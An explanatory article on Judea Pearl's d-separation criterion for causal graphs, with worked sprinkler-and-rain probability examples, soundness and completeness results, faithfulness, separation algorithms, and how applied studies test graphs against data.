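# D-separation: Pearl's criterion for reading independencies off causal graphs

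## The rule and how to apply it

D-separation is a criterion for reading independencies off a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows connect variables. The "d" stands for "directional". The criterion uses the arrows alone to determine whether two variables, X and Y, must be independent given a set of other variables, Z. This means that once an observer knows the values of Z, learning Y does not change the probabilities of X. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the criterion in the 1980s with his students Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger, for AI programs that had to reason under uncertainty. It later became a basic tool of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data.

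### A table too large to store

Expert systems, the programs of the early 1980s that imitated a specialist's judgement, used if-then rules. According to a Communications of the ACM profile of Pearl, the 2011 Turing Award winner, he complained that such systems were brittle and that it was hard to find the rule at fault after a wrong answer. Probability theory offered a principled way to handle uncertain knowledge, but few people in the field used it. Many early systems relied instead on "certainty factors", numerical weights with their own rules for combining them. Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, recalls that researchers avoided probability because they presumed it would require an exponential number of joint probabilities.

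Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, noted that a program dealing with n yes-or-no propositions would need a table of 2ⁿ entries, one for each combination of answers. Thirty propositions would require more than a billion entries, and finding the probability of a single proposition would mean adding up half of them. Pearl thought he could explain how people reason about uncertain matters without such a table. People who hesitate to put a number on a conditional probability can usually say at once whether two things are related. He concluded that judgements of dependence are more basic to human reasoning than numerical probabilities. That conclusion is speculative, but the engineering proposal does not depend on it. If most variables directly affect only a few others, a program can store those local relationships instead of the full table.

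To exploit this, a program needs to know which independencies its local relationships imply. Pearl gave the criterion at a 1985 workshop, in *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, and refined its wording in the 1986 article and a 1988 book. Verma proved in 1986 that the rule is sound, meaning that every independence it identifies is genuine. The proof appears in Verma and Pearl's *Causal Networks* (1988). Geiger and Pearl proved in *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988) that the rule is also complete, meaning that no other criterion based on the arrows alone can find more independencies.

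### Parents, descendants and the Markov condition

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of variables with arrows between them, where following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are its children, their children, and so on.

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a section for Stuart Russell's AI textbook, uses a graph of five variables that will serve here with one small change (a person slips, where Pearl's pavement is merely slippery). Its arrows are:

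- season → sprinkler
- season → rain
- sprinkler → wet pavement
- rain → wet pavement
- wet pavement → slip

The season affects how often it rains and how often somebody runs the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and a wet pavement makes people slip.

What connects such a drawing to probabilities is the Markov condition, the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For the slip, this means that once an observer knows the state of the pavement, the season, the sprinkler and the rain are of no further help in predicting it. The condition has an equivalent form as a product:

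P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows how the product follows. List the variables so that parents always come before their children. Ordinary probability theory then allows anyone to write the joint probability as a chain of factors, each variable conditional on everything earlier in the list:

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season, sprinkler) × P(wet | season, sprinkler, rain) × P(slip | season, sprinkler, rain, wet)

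The Markov condition now strikes out whatever is not a parent. The sprinkler drops out of the factor for rain, the season out of the factor for wetness, and everything except wetness out of the factor for the slip. What remains is

P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slip | wet)

If all five variables have two values, the full table needs 31 independent numbers and the product needs 11. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For thirty such variables with at most three parents each, the product needs at most 240 numbers, while the full table needs about a billion.

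The Markov condition is an assumption that can be false. It fails most often because the graph leaves out a shared cause. A graph without the season implies that rain and sprinkler are independent, which is false if sprinklers run mostly in a dry summer. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists stranger cases, such as variables that overlap in definition, common causes that the modeller has measured too coarsely, and pairs of quantum particles whose measurements always agree or always disagree with no local common cause to explain it. Pearl and Verma proved that the condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents plus an error term and the error terms are independent. Pearl therefore treats it as a sign that the modeller has included enough variables. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, whose book is the other standard work on causal graphs, treat it more as an empirical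 claim about well-chosen variables. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that it need not hold in genuinely indeterministic systems.

### What causal arrows add

The probability theory so far doesn't require an arrow to mean "causes". In his textbook section, Pearl points out that the network fire → smoke can be reversed to smoke → fire and still represent the same joint distribution, with Bayes' rule supplying the reversed conditional probabilities. Any ordering of the variables will work, but a bad one requires many more arrows. Pearl's 1986 article describes a set of coins and a detector that goes off if any coin lands heads. If the coins come first, each coin needs only one arrow, to the detector. If the detector comes first, the graph needs an arrow between every pair of variables, because the coins are no longer independent once the detector has gone off.

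People find the causal ordering natural, and Pearl's group used it for its networks from the start. "We believed we were doing statistics, not causation," he says in the interview *Causal Inference* (2022).

A causal reading of the graph assumes more. An arrow from A to B now means that A directly helps determine the value of B, and each variable has its own mechanism, which does not change when someone intervenes on another variable. These assumptions let the graph represent interventions. Switching the sprinkler on by hand overrides its usual mechanism, so the modeller deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, fixes the sprinkler at "on", and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from observing that the sprinkler is on. In the product above, the factor P(sprinkler | season) disappears and the other four stay.

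### Chain, fork and collider

A path is a sequence of connected edges, whichever way the arrows point. Information can travel with or against the arrows, since we can predict a wet pavement from rain and infer rain from a wet pavement. Whether information gets through depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along the way.

In a chain, such as rain → wet pavement → slip, the middle variable passes the dependence on. Rain makes a slip more likely only by wetting the pavement, so if an observer already knows whether the pavement is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability of a slip. Knowing the middle variable also removes the dependence in a fork, such as sprinkler ← season → rain, where the two outer variables are correlated because they share a cause.

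A collider is a variable at which two arrowheads meet, as in sprinkler → wet pavement ← rain. Two causes give no information about each other through a shared effect until someone observes it, so observing a collider creates dependence instead of removing it. Pearl's 1985 paper illustrates this with a physician who finds evidence for one disease and then thinks the patient's other possible diseases less likely, even though a patient can have two at once. This pattern is usually called "explaining away", and the tutorial *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) mentions that statisticians know it as Berkson's paradox. The pattern is also the reason for using directed graphs here. In an undirected graph, where separation just means that Z cuts every route, two independent causes of one effect would have to appear directly connected.

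Observing a descendant of a collider has the same effect as observing the collider, but weaker. If we hear that a pedestrian slipped, we have indirect evidence that the pavement was wet, and learning that the sprinkler was on then makes rain less likely. The full definition therefore has to mention descendants.

A set Z blocks a path if the path contains either

- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
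- a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

A path that Z does not block is active. Z d-separates two sets of variables X and Y if it blocks every path between a member of X and a member of Y. Otherwise X and Y are d-connected given Z.

A single block is enough to close a path, but two variables are d-separated only if every path between them is blocked. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. Wet pavement, for example, is a collider on the path from sprinkler to rain but the middle of a chain on the path from rain to slip.

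### The rule with numbers

Let the two seasons be equally likely, with these probabilities:

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Within a season, rain and the sprinkler are independent. The pavement is wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and dry otherwise. The probability of a slip is 0.5 on a wet pavement and 0.1 on a dry one.

Two paths connect sprinkler and rain, one through the fork at the season and one through the collider at the pavement. With nothing observed, the collider blocks its path but the fork is active, so the rule allows a dependence. Averaged over the seasons, the probability of rain is 0.2 and the probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.3. Both happen with probability 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.04, so P(rain | sprinkler) = 0.04 / 0.3, or about 0.133. This is lower than 0.2 because a running sprinkler suggests summer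 (the odds are now five to one), and summers are dry. If the observer knows that it is winter, the season blocks the fork and the probability of rain is 0.3 whether or not the sprinkler is on. Someone who switches the sprinkler on by hand learns nothing about the season, so the probability of rain stays at 0.2.

With the season fixed at winter, only the collider matters. A winter pavement is dry only if there is neither rain nor sprinkler, which has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so it is wet with probability 0.37. Rain always wets the pavement, so for an observer who sees it wet, P(rain | wet, winter) = 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81. This probability falls to 0.30 if the observer then learns that the sprinkler ran, and rises to 1 if the sprinkler was off. It falls all the way to the winter average because a running sprinkler guarantees a wet pavement in this example, so the wetness gives no further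 evidence about rain. If the sprinkler sometimes missed the pavement, the probability would still fall, but not as far as 0.30.

The descendant clause applies when we learn that someone slipped but not whether the pavement was wet. In winter a slip has probability 0.37 × 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.248. Rain and a slip occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so P(rain | slip, winter) is about 0.60. This is less than 0.81 because a slip is weaker evidence of rain than wet pavement is. If we also learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain again falls to 0.30. Without the descendant clause, the rule would wrongly imply that rain and sprinkler are independent here.

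In the chain example, the season varies again. The probability of a slip is 0.5 if it rained and 0.23 if it did not, so rain is informative about slipping. Once the observer knows that the pavement is wet, the probability is 0.5 whether or not it rained. A second path runs from rain to slip through the season and the sprinkler, but the same observation blocks it because the wet pavement is also the middle of a chain on that path (sprinkler → wet pavement → slip).

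These checks save a lot of computation in a program with hundreds of variables. Geiger, Verma and Pearl, in *d-Separation* (1989), describe the typical query as a request for the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence. If the evidence d-separates a variable from the hypothesis, that variable's value cannot change the answer, and the program can determine this before it does any arithmetic.

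### From separation to causal effects

The same rule, applied after deleting certain arrows, also shows which variables a researcher should adjust for when estimating a causal effect without an experiment. In the sprinkler example, the probability of a slip is 0.191 on days when the sprinkler happens to be off, but 0.18 if somebody forces it off, because days without the sprinkler are more often rainy winter days. Pearl's back-door criterion (1993) requires a set of variables that contains no descendant of the cause and blocks every path that enters the cause through an arrowhead. The second condition is equivalent to requiring that the set d-separate cause from outcome after the arrows out of the cause are deleted. Here the only such path is sprinkler ← season → rain → wet pavement → slip, and either season or rain blocks it. Averaging the slip rate over the seasons gives 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5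 × 0.14 = 0.18, and averaging over rain gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a researcher with no record of the season can use the rain instead. Pearl's do-calculus generalises this to three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* states the condition for each as a d-separation test. Let Y be the outcome, X the variables already under intervention, W the observed variables and Z the variables to which the rule is applied. In each test, X and W together must d-separate Y from Z. If they do so with the arrows into X deleted, an observation of Z can be dropped. If they do so with the arrows out of Z deleted too, intervening on Z is equivalent to observing it. An intervention on Z can be dropped if the separation holds after deleting the arrows into X and then those into any member of Z that is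 not an ancestor of W, which is why switching on the sprinkler leaves the probability of rain at 0.2. The back-door criterion follows from these rules, as Huang and Valtorta note in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006). They and, independently, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved that the three rules suffice to derive every causal effect that the graph and the observed probabilities determine.

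## What has been proved about the rule

D-separation is defined by a graph's arrows, not by probabilities, so inferring independence from it requires a proof. The soundness and completeness theorems provide that proof, but neither guarantees that d-connected variables are dependent in a particular population. Much of the later work concerns this limitation.

### Soundness

X ⊥ Y | Z means that X and Y are independent given Z. Conditional independence obeys four rules of inference in every probability distribution, and Pearl's group called any relation that obeys all four a semi-graphoid.

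| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y \| Z implies Y ⊥ X \| Z | If Y is irrelevant to X, X is irrelevant to Y |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ {Y, W} \| Z implies X ⊥ Y \| Z | If two facts together are irrelevant, each is irrelevant alone |
| Weak union | X ⊥ {Y, W} \| Z implies X ⊥ W \| {Z, Y} | Learning one irrelevant fact does not make the other relevant |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| {Z, Y} imply X ⊥ {Y, W} \| Z | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once Y is known, both together are irrelevant |

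The premises for these rules come from an ordered list. The modeller arranges the variables so that parents come before children and states, for each one, that it is independent of its other predecessors given its parents. For the sprinkler graph the list has three entries that are not trivial:

- rain ⊥ sprinkler | season
- wet ⊥ season | {sprinkler, rain}
- slip ⊥ {season, sprinkler, rain} | wet

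The graph also d-separates season from slip given sprinkler and rain. This independence is not on the list, but it can be derived from it. Weak union applied to the last entry gives slip ⊥ season | {wet, sprinkler, rain}, and the entry for wet pavement gives wet ⊥ season | {sprinkler, rain}. Symmetry swaps the sides of both statements, and contraction then combines them into season ⊥ {wet, slip} | {sprinkler, rain}. Decomposition removes wet, which leaves season ⊥ slip | {sprinkler, rain}.

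Verma and Pearl show by induction that such a derivation always exists. They remove the last variable in the ordering, which has no children, and assume that the theorem holds for the smaller graph. If Z d-separates the removed variable from Y, then Z must also d-separate Y from every parent of that variable outside Z, because otherwise an active path could continue down the parent's arrow. By the induction assumption, those parents are therefore independent of Y given Z. The list includes the independence of the last variable from Y given its parents, and contraction combines the two independencies. If the last variable is in the conditioning set instead, it can only be a collider, so observing it can open paths but never block them, and a similar argument applies.

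The proof uses nothing about probability except the four axioms, so it also applies to partial correlations and to certain dependencies between the columns of a database. Verma and Pearl also proved the converse, that every statement derivable from the list by the axioms is a d-separation. These results left open whether probability theory implies independencies that cannot be derived from the axioms.

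### Completeness

Geiger and Pearl settled this by constructing a counterexample for every d-connected pair. For two variables that Z does not separate, they choose an active path with as few colliders as possible. They keep only the arrows on that path and, for each collider outside Z, those on one directed path to its nearest descendant in Z. At most one path then joins any two variables.

They then give the variables a joint normal distribution. Two variables joined by a collider-free path of length l have correlation ρˡ, for some small nonzero ρ, and all other pairs have correlation zero. This distribution satisfies every entry on the list for the reduced graph. Deleting arrows can only add independencies, so the distribution also fits the original graph. A determinant calculation shows that the chosen pair is dependent given Z.

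One example is the relationship between sprinkler and rain given the season and a slip, with all the variables treated as continuous. The construction keeps sprinkler → wet pavement ← rain and wet pavement → slip. With ρ = 0.4, sprinkler and rain are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.16 with the slip. Their correlation given the slip is −0.16² / (1 − 0.16²), or about −0.026. This is small, but a single distribution with any dependence shows that the graph does not imply independence.

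Two d-connected variables may be dependent, but they don't have to be. If winter and summer were equally rainy, season and rain would be independent despite the arrow between them.

Even with a separate counterexample for each pair, a graph might still imply that at least one of two independencies holds without implying which. Ruling this out requires strong completeness, meaning that a single distribution shows all the dependencies at once. Geiger and Pearl constructed such a distribution by giving each variable a list of values, one from each of their separate distributions, and making those distributions independent of each other. An independence holds in the combination only if it holds in every component. The resulting variables can take very many values, however, and the construction does not show whether such a distribution exists for ordinary yes-or-no variables. In 1995 Christopher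 Meek, then at Carnegie Mellon University, proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that one exists for discrete variables with any fixed number of values, including two.

### Faithfulness

A distribution is faithful to a graph if it contains no independencies beyond those implied by d-separation. Methods that reconstruct a graph from statistical tests usually assume faithfulness. Meek showed that, for a given graph and discrete variables, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero, so if someone fills in the conditional probability tables at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful result is zero.

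The reason is that an extra independence requires an exact equation to hold. X and Y are independent given Z only if, for all their values,

P(x, y, z) P(z) = P(x, z) P(y, z)

Each probability here is a sum of products of table entries, so the condition is a polynomial equation in those entries. For sprinkler and rain with nothing observed, it reduces to

w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂) = 0

where w is the probability of winter, r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities of rain in winter and summer, and s₁ and s₂ are those of the sprinkler. The equation holds only if one season is certain or if one of the two variables ignores the season. The solutions of a polynomial equation have no volume unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, just as a curve has no area. Completeness for single statements rules out the exception, because it supplies table entries for which the equation fails. A graph has finitely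 many d-connected statements, and finitely many sets without volume still have no volume together.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had proved the corresponding result for linear models with normal noise. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extend the idea to distributions of any form. They show that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful. This sense of "typical" differs from the one based on measure zero, since a set can be negligible in one sense and large in the other.

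These theorems are less reassuring than they sound. Let X and two noise terms e and e′ be independent, each with variance 1, and let

Y = 2X + e

Z = Y − 2X + e′

The graph has arrows X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z, so X and Z are d-connected. But the effects along the two routes from X to Z cancel exactly, leaving Z = e + e′, which is independent of X. Exact cancellation is unlikely if the coefficients are random, but some systems are designed to produce it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that turns up the heating when someone opens a window. If it compensates perfectly, opening the window has no net effect on the room's temperature.

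Near-cancellations are a more general problem. Changing the coefficient from −2 to −1.9 makes the distribution faithful again, but the correlation between X and Z is only 0.1 / √2.01, or about 0.07. Detecting it takes roughly 1,600 samples (at the 5% significance level with 80% power). A researcher with 200 samples would probably conclude that X and Z are independent. Meek suggested that the interesting questions about learning graphs from data concern near violations.

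Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near-zero partial correlations are between d-connected variables. They generated random linear models with ten variables, an average of two neighbours per variable, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In about 90% of the models, at least one d-connected pair had a partial correlation below 0.01 for some conditioning set. About 70% had one below 0.001, which would take nearly eight million samples to detect by the same standard.

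Those percentages partly reflect how many chances each model has to fail. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, and one weak correlation is enough for a model to fail. But Uhler and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they checked just the pairs joined by an arrow and smaller conditioning sets, the cases that matter most to the PC algorithm, a widely used reconstruction method. Keeping the coefficients well away from zero helped in sparse graphs but hardly at all in dense ones, where many more paths can cancel.

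In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Jiji Zhang and Spirtes proposed the stronger assumption that every d-connected pair has a partial correlation above some fixed minimum. Under this assumption, one can choose a sample size in advance that is adequate whatever the true distribution. The distributions it excludes no longer have measure zero, so the argument from random parameters does not support it. The measure-zero result is good evidence that exact coincidences are rare in systems nobody has tuned, but it gives little reason to infer a missing arrow from a missing correlation in a finite sample.

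### Deterministic variables

Variables can also be independent without being d-separated when some variables in the graph are exact functions of others. In the numerical example, rain and the sprinkler determine whether the pavement is wet. Suppose a wet pavement also makes cyclists skid, so the graph has an arrow from wet pavement to skid. Conditioning only on rain and the sprinkler leaves the fork slip ← wet pavement → skid active, so slip and skid are not d-separated. But once rain and the sprinkler are known, so is the state of the pavement, and a slip gives no further information about a skid.

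Geiger and Verma extended the rule to graphs in which some variables are functions of their parents. Their version also blocks a chain or fork when Z determines the middle variable without containing it. The 1988 papers call it ID-separation, and later authors call it D-separation, with a capital D. It is sound and complete when the modeller specifies which variables are functions of their parents, but it does not use every feature of those functions. For example, if a calendar always shows the correct season, reading it makes sprinkler and rain independent. The extended rule does not identify this independence because it only accounts for parents determining their children.

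*Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (Mooij, 2026) uses the same idea in B-separation, a criterion for systems of equations that can include feedback. Once the water level in a bathtub has settled, the inflow and the drain size determine the pressure at the drain. Knowing both therefore blocks a chain or fork through the pressure, even if nobody has measured the pressure itself.

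### A definition without probability

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, go further and remove probability altogether. In their setting each variable is a function of its parents and of a background term of its own, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. They ask whether a change in one variable, U, can force a change in another, V, while the variables in Z keep their values. The test has three stages:

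1. **Change.** Start with the variables in Z at their required values and give U a new value. Only the background terms of U and its unblocked ancestors may change, meaning ancestors with a directed path to U that does not pass through Z.
2. **Repair.** If this disturbs a variable in Z, restore it by changing background terms of that variable or its unblocked ancestors. A repair may disturb other members of Z, which then need repairs of their own.
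3. **Check.** Once every member of Z has its required value again and U still has its new one, compare V with its original value.

U and V are semantically separated if V always ends up unchanged, whatever the functions, the starting values and the permitted repairs.

If Z contains only the season, turning the sprinkler off by changing its background term changes neither the season nor the rain. Suppose Z also contains the wet pavement, and the sprinkler starts on with no rain. Turning the sprinkler off then leaves the pavement dry, so a repair is needed to make it wet again. One permitted repair is to make it rain, so sprinkler and rain are no longer separated, which is a form of explaining away that involves no probabilities.

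The restriction on repairs matters when one observed variable causes another. In the graph U → A → B ← V, with A and B both in Z, a change to U disturbs A, which in turn disturbs B. Without the restriction, someone could repair B by changing V and wrongly conclude that U and V are connected. The definition allows only A to be repaired at this point, and repairing A also restores B.

Zhang and colleagues prove that semantic separation coincides with d-separation for every graph, provided the variables can take at least two values. They checked the proof in Rocq, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. The definition of semantic separation is longer than that of d-separation, and they do not propose it as a practical test. It is useful because it explains the odd-looking treatment of colliders, which follows from having to hold an effect fixed while one of its causes changes.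 The definition also quantifies over all possible functions, so a failure of separation still means only that U may affect V or share a source of variation with it.

### Algorithms

Applying the original definition directly would mean examining every path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. The search that Geiger and colleagues published in 1989 finds all the variables that Z d-separates from X in time proportional to the number of arrows:

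1. Mark every variable in Z and all its ancestors. These are the variables that let dependence through when they are colliders.
2. Replace each arrow with two links, one in each direction, so that the search can move against the arrows.
3. Start at X and follow every link to a neighbour.
4. On arriving at a variable, continue to a different neighbour if the variable is a marked collider between the two links, or if it is not a collider and lies outside Z. Follow each link at most once.
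5. When no permitted links remain, every variable outside X and Z that the search has not reached is d-separated from X.

The search keeps track of links because the links it can follow out of a variable depend on the link it arrived by. Starting from the sprinkler with the season known, it reaches the wet pavement and continues to slip. It cannot reach rain, because the pavement is an unmarked collider on one route and the known season blocks the other. If the observer also knows that someone slipped, step 1 marks the pavement and the search can reach rain through it.

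The same procedure can determine which probability tables a calculation needs. Geiger and colleagues add a dummy parent to each variable, representing the numbers in its table, and check whether the evidence d-separates that parent from the variable in the query. For the probability of rain with no evidence, the sprinkler's dummy parent is d-separated from rain because the sprinkler is an unobserved collider between its dummy parent and the season. Changing the sprinkler's probabilities therefore does not change the chance of rain. Seeing the sprinkler on makes rain less likely, and once the sprinkler is observed, the calculation needs its table. Someone building an expert system can use this check to avoid asking a specialist for numbers that cannot affect the answer.

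Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues proposed a different method, which turns the problem into ordinary separation in an undirected graph. It keeps only the variables in X, Y and Z and their ancestors, joins any two parents of a common child, and removes the arrowheads. The resulting graph is called the moral graph because it "marries" the parents. X and Y are d-separated if every remaining path between them passes through Z. When only the season is known, the method discards wet pavement and slip, and the one remaining path from sprinkler to rain passes through the season. If a slip is also known, all five variables stay and a new link joins sprinkler directly to rain, so the two are not d-separated. The method is easy to do by hand, but joining the parents can add a number of links proportional to the square of the number of variables. Finding every variable separated from X also requires building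 a new graph for each candidate.

Ross Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm (1998) simplifies the search by using walks, which may visit a variable more than once. A walk is open if all its colliders are in Z and none of its other variables are, so no separate clause about descendants is needed. For example, if we observe only that someone has slipped, the walk sprinkler → wet pavement → slip ← wet pavement ← rain is open, because slip is an observed collider and the unobserved wet pavement is the middle of a chain both times it appears. An algorithm can check each step using only the directions of two arrows and whether the current variable is in Z, without marking ancestors first.

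Chavira-Flores, Weichwald and Henckel (2026), in *Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria*, apply this approach to five other criteria, including ones for processes that unfold over time and for causal models with feedback. They express each criterion as a short table of permitted steps, sometimes with a small memory. For example, one criterion allows at most one collider on a walk, so the search records whether it has already passed one. Four of the five run in linear time, like d-separation. The exception is σ-separation, for models with feedback, which has to check whether variables lie on a common cycle. On sparse graphs with 4,096 variables, they report average times of 0.68 milliseconds for d-separation and 92 milliseconds for σ-separation. They also found that two published definitions of δ-separation, one of the time-based criteria, give different answers on a graph with three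 variables.

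## Testing a graph against data

Because d-separation is sound, a clear dependence in the data where a causal graph implies independence is evidence against the graph. Evidence in favour is harder to get, because different graphs can imply the same independencies and tests on small samples often miss a real dependence.

### Testable implications

The five variables of the sprinkler graph form ten pairs. Arrows join five of these pairs, and each of the other five gives an independence to test.

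| Pair without an arrow | Implied independence |
|---|---|
| Sprinkler and rain | rain ⊥ sprinkler \| season |
| Season and wet pavement | wet ⊥ season \| {sprinkler, rain} |
| Season and slip | slip ⊥ season \| wet |
| Sprinkler and slip | slip ⊥ sprinkler \| wet |
| Rain and slip | slip ⊥ rain \| wet |

To test whether the sprinkler and rain are independent given the season, a researcher would compare days with and without the sprinkler, first in winter and then in summer. If the graph is right, it should rain on about 30% of both groups of days in winter and about 10% of both in summer. The three tests for slips are slightly weaker than the Markov condition, which makes a slip independent of season, sprinkler and rain jointly, given its direct causes. They are weaker because two variables can matter in combination even if neither matters alone. A stricter set of tests would add season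 to the conditioning set for the sprinkler test, and both season and sprinkler to the set for the rain test.

All these predictions come from missing arrows, so a modeller who adds arrows out of caution makes the graph easier to defend. Adding season → slip removes the third row of the table and leaves the first two unchanged. The last two then hold only if we condition on both season and wetness. A graph that joins all ten pairs implies no independencies, so no data set can contradict it in this way. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health articles from 1999 to 2017, of which 144 made a graph available. Four of those graphs had every possible arrow, and the median graph had 46% of the possible arrows.

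### Graphs that pass the same tests

Reversing the arrow from season to sprinkler gives sprinkler → season → rain. The sprinkler can't cause the season, but this graph still implies all five independencies in the table, because observing season blocks the path whether season is the middle of a chain or of a fork. Graphs that imply exactly the same conditional independencies are Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them, however large the sample.

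The error matters when someone intervenes on the sprinkler. In the false graph the sprinkler has no parents, so switching it on is equivalent to observing it on. The probability of rain should then fall from 0.2 to about 0.133, but in the true graph it stays at 0.2.

Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a collider is unshielded if the two variables pointing into it are not adjacent. The only unshielded collider in the sprinkler graph is the wet pavement, between sprinkler and rain. The chain rain → season → sprinkler, or its reverse, therefore gives an equivalent graph, but sprinkler → season ← rain does not, because it creates a second unshielded collider. Reversing wet pavement → slip would also create new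 ones. The three equivalent graphs therefore share the arrows into the pavement and the slip but differ in the two arrows at the season. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the usual way to draw such a class, which leaves arrowheads off the edges whose direction the independencies do not determine. Common sense is enough to determine the direction here, but it helps less with variables such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

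Hidden variables remove some tests altogether. If nobody recorded the season, only the independence of slips from sprinkler and from rain, given wetness, remains testable. Hidden variables can also leave restrictions that are not independencies. In the chain A → B → C → D, let a hidden variable affect both B and D. No set of observed variables then d-separates A from D, but the sum

∑ᵦ P(b | a) P(d | a, b, c)

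taken over the values b of B, must be the same for every value of A. The sum equals the probability of d if someone sets C to c by hand, and A affects D only through C. Restrictions of this type are known as Verma constraints, after Thomas Verma. A researcher who tests only independencies will miss them.

### Three graphs in applied research

Researchers who do test their graphs get very different results, partly because they use different rules for what counts as a failure.

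Temple, Rosinski and colleagues (2026), in *Too threatened to try*, asked why scientists study some species of rays and skates more than others. Their graph covers 651 species and implies 35 independencies. One is that the depth at which a species lives is independent of the wealth of the countries in its range, given the size of that range. All 35 passed a test in which an independence failed only if the p-value, corrected for multiple tests, was below 0.05 and R², the share of variance explained, was above 0.05.

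In *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children*, Arregi, Lertxundi and colleagues (2022) ran 165 tests on two versions of a graph, one for parent-reported sleep and one for sleep recorded by a wrist sensor. Four tests were significant, all with p between 0.04 and 0.05.

*Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure* (Naskinova, Kolev and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 independencies on a sample of more than 25,000 people from a US health survey and reported that 46 failed. Three of the 46 have p-values above the study's corrected threshold of 0.001, so 43 is the more accurate count.

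A small sample or a strict significance threshold makes it easier for a graph to pass, because the null hypothesis is the researcher's own graph. In most research, the researcher hopes to reject the null hypothesis, so both make success harder. The results therefore don't show that the first two graphs are good and the third is bad.

In the sprinkler example, suppose wet pavements are slightly more slippery in winter, with a slip probability of 0.52 against 0.48 in summer. The true graph then has an arrow from season to slip, which the five-node graph wrongly omits. Among wet days, the correlation between season and slip is about 0.04. A test at the 5% level would almost certainly detect this correlation with 25,000 wet days. With 377, the number of children in the noise study, it would detect it about 12% of the time, and with 135, the number who wore a sensor, about 7%. Under the rule for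 the rays, no sample would be large enough, because R² is only 0.0015.

An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which is a large correlation to ignore. With 651 species, a simple correlation of about 0.13 would be significant after the correction, so many borderline cases probably depend on the R² condition. Naskinova and colleagues regard partial correlations above 0.05 as practically significant, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.0025. They report a partial correlation for 26 of their failures, and 13 are below that threshold. Only three of the 26 would have failed under the rule used for the rays.

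But those three failures are serious. Fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, have a partial correlation of 0.80, almost certainly because both measure the same underlying condition. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure have a partial correlation of 0.38. The graph implies that both correlations are zero. It also implies that age and waist circumference are independent with nothing held fixed, which is implausible for adults. Naskinova and colleagues acknowledge that the true process probably has more arrows or unmeasured common causes, and they switched to a model with latent variables for part of the analysis. They still used the original graph to choose covariates for their matched comparisons, and the failures are a good reason to doubt that choice.

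If all 165 independencies in the noise study held, about eight tests should be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the four significant results are no cause for concern. But Arregi and colleagues had already tested a first version of the graph and added three relationships, such as one between sex and physical activity. Adding an arrow removes the implication that failed, so the final graph passed partly because of these revisions. They also report that they could detect only associations with an R² of at least roughly 10% in the full sample and 30% in the sensor group.

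The 165 tests are also not 165 separate pieces of evidence, because the semi-graphoid axioms allow some independencies to be derived from others, as with season ⊥ slip | {sprinkler, rain} in the previous section. Testing a derived independence adds little once the ones it follows from have passed. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, show that such tests can make a graph look better supported than it is. They recommend checking results that follow from the graph but not from the laws of probability. For the sprinkler graph, one candidate is the prediction that rain and sprinkler become dependent when the pavement is wet. This prediction assumes faithfulness, so near-cancellations could still mislead the researcher.

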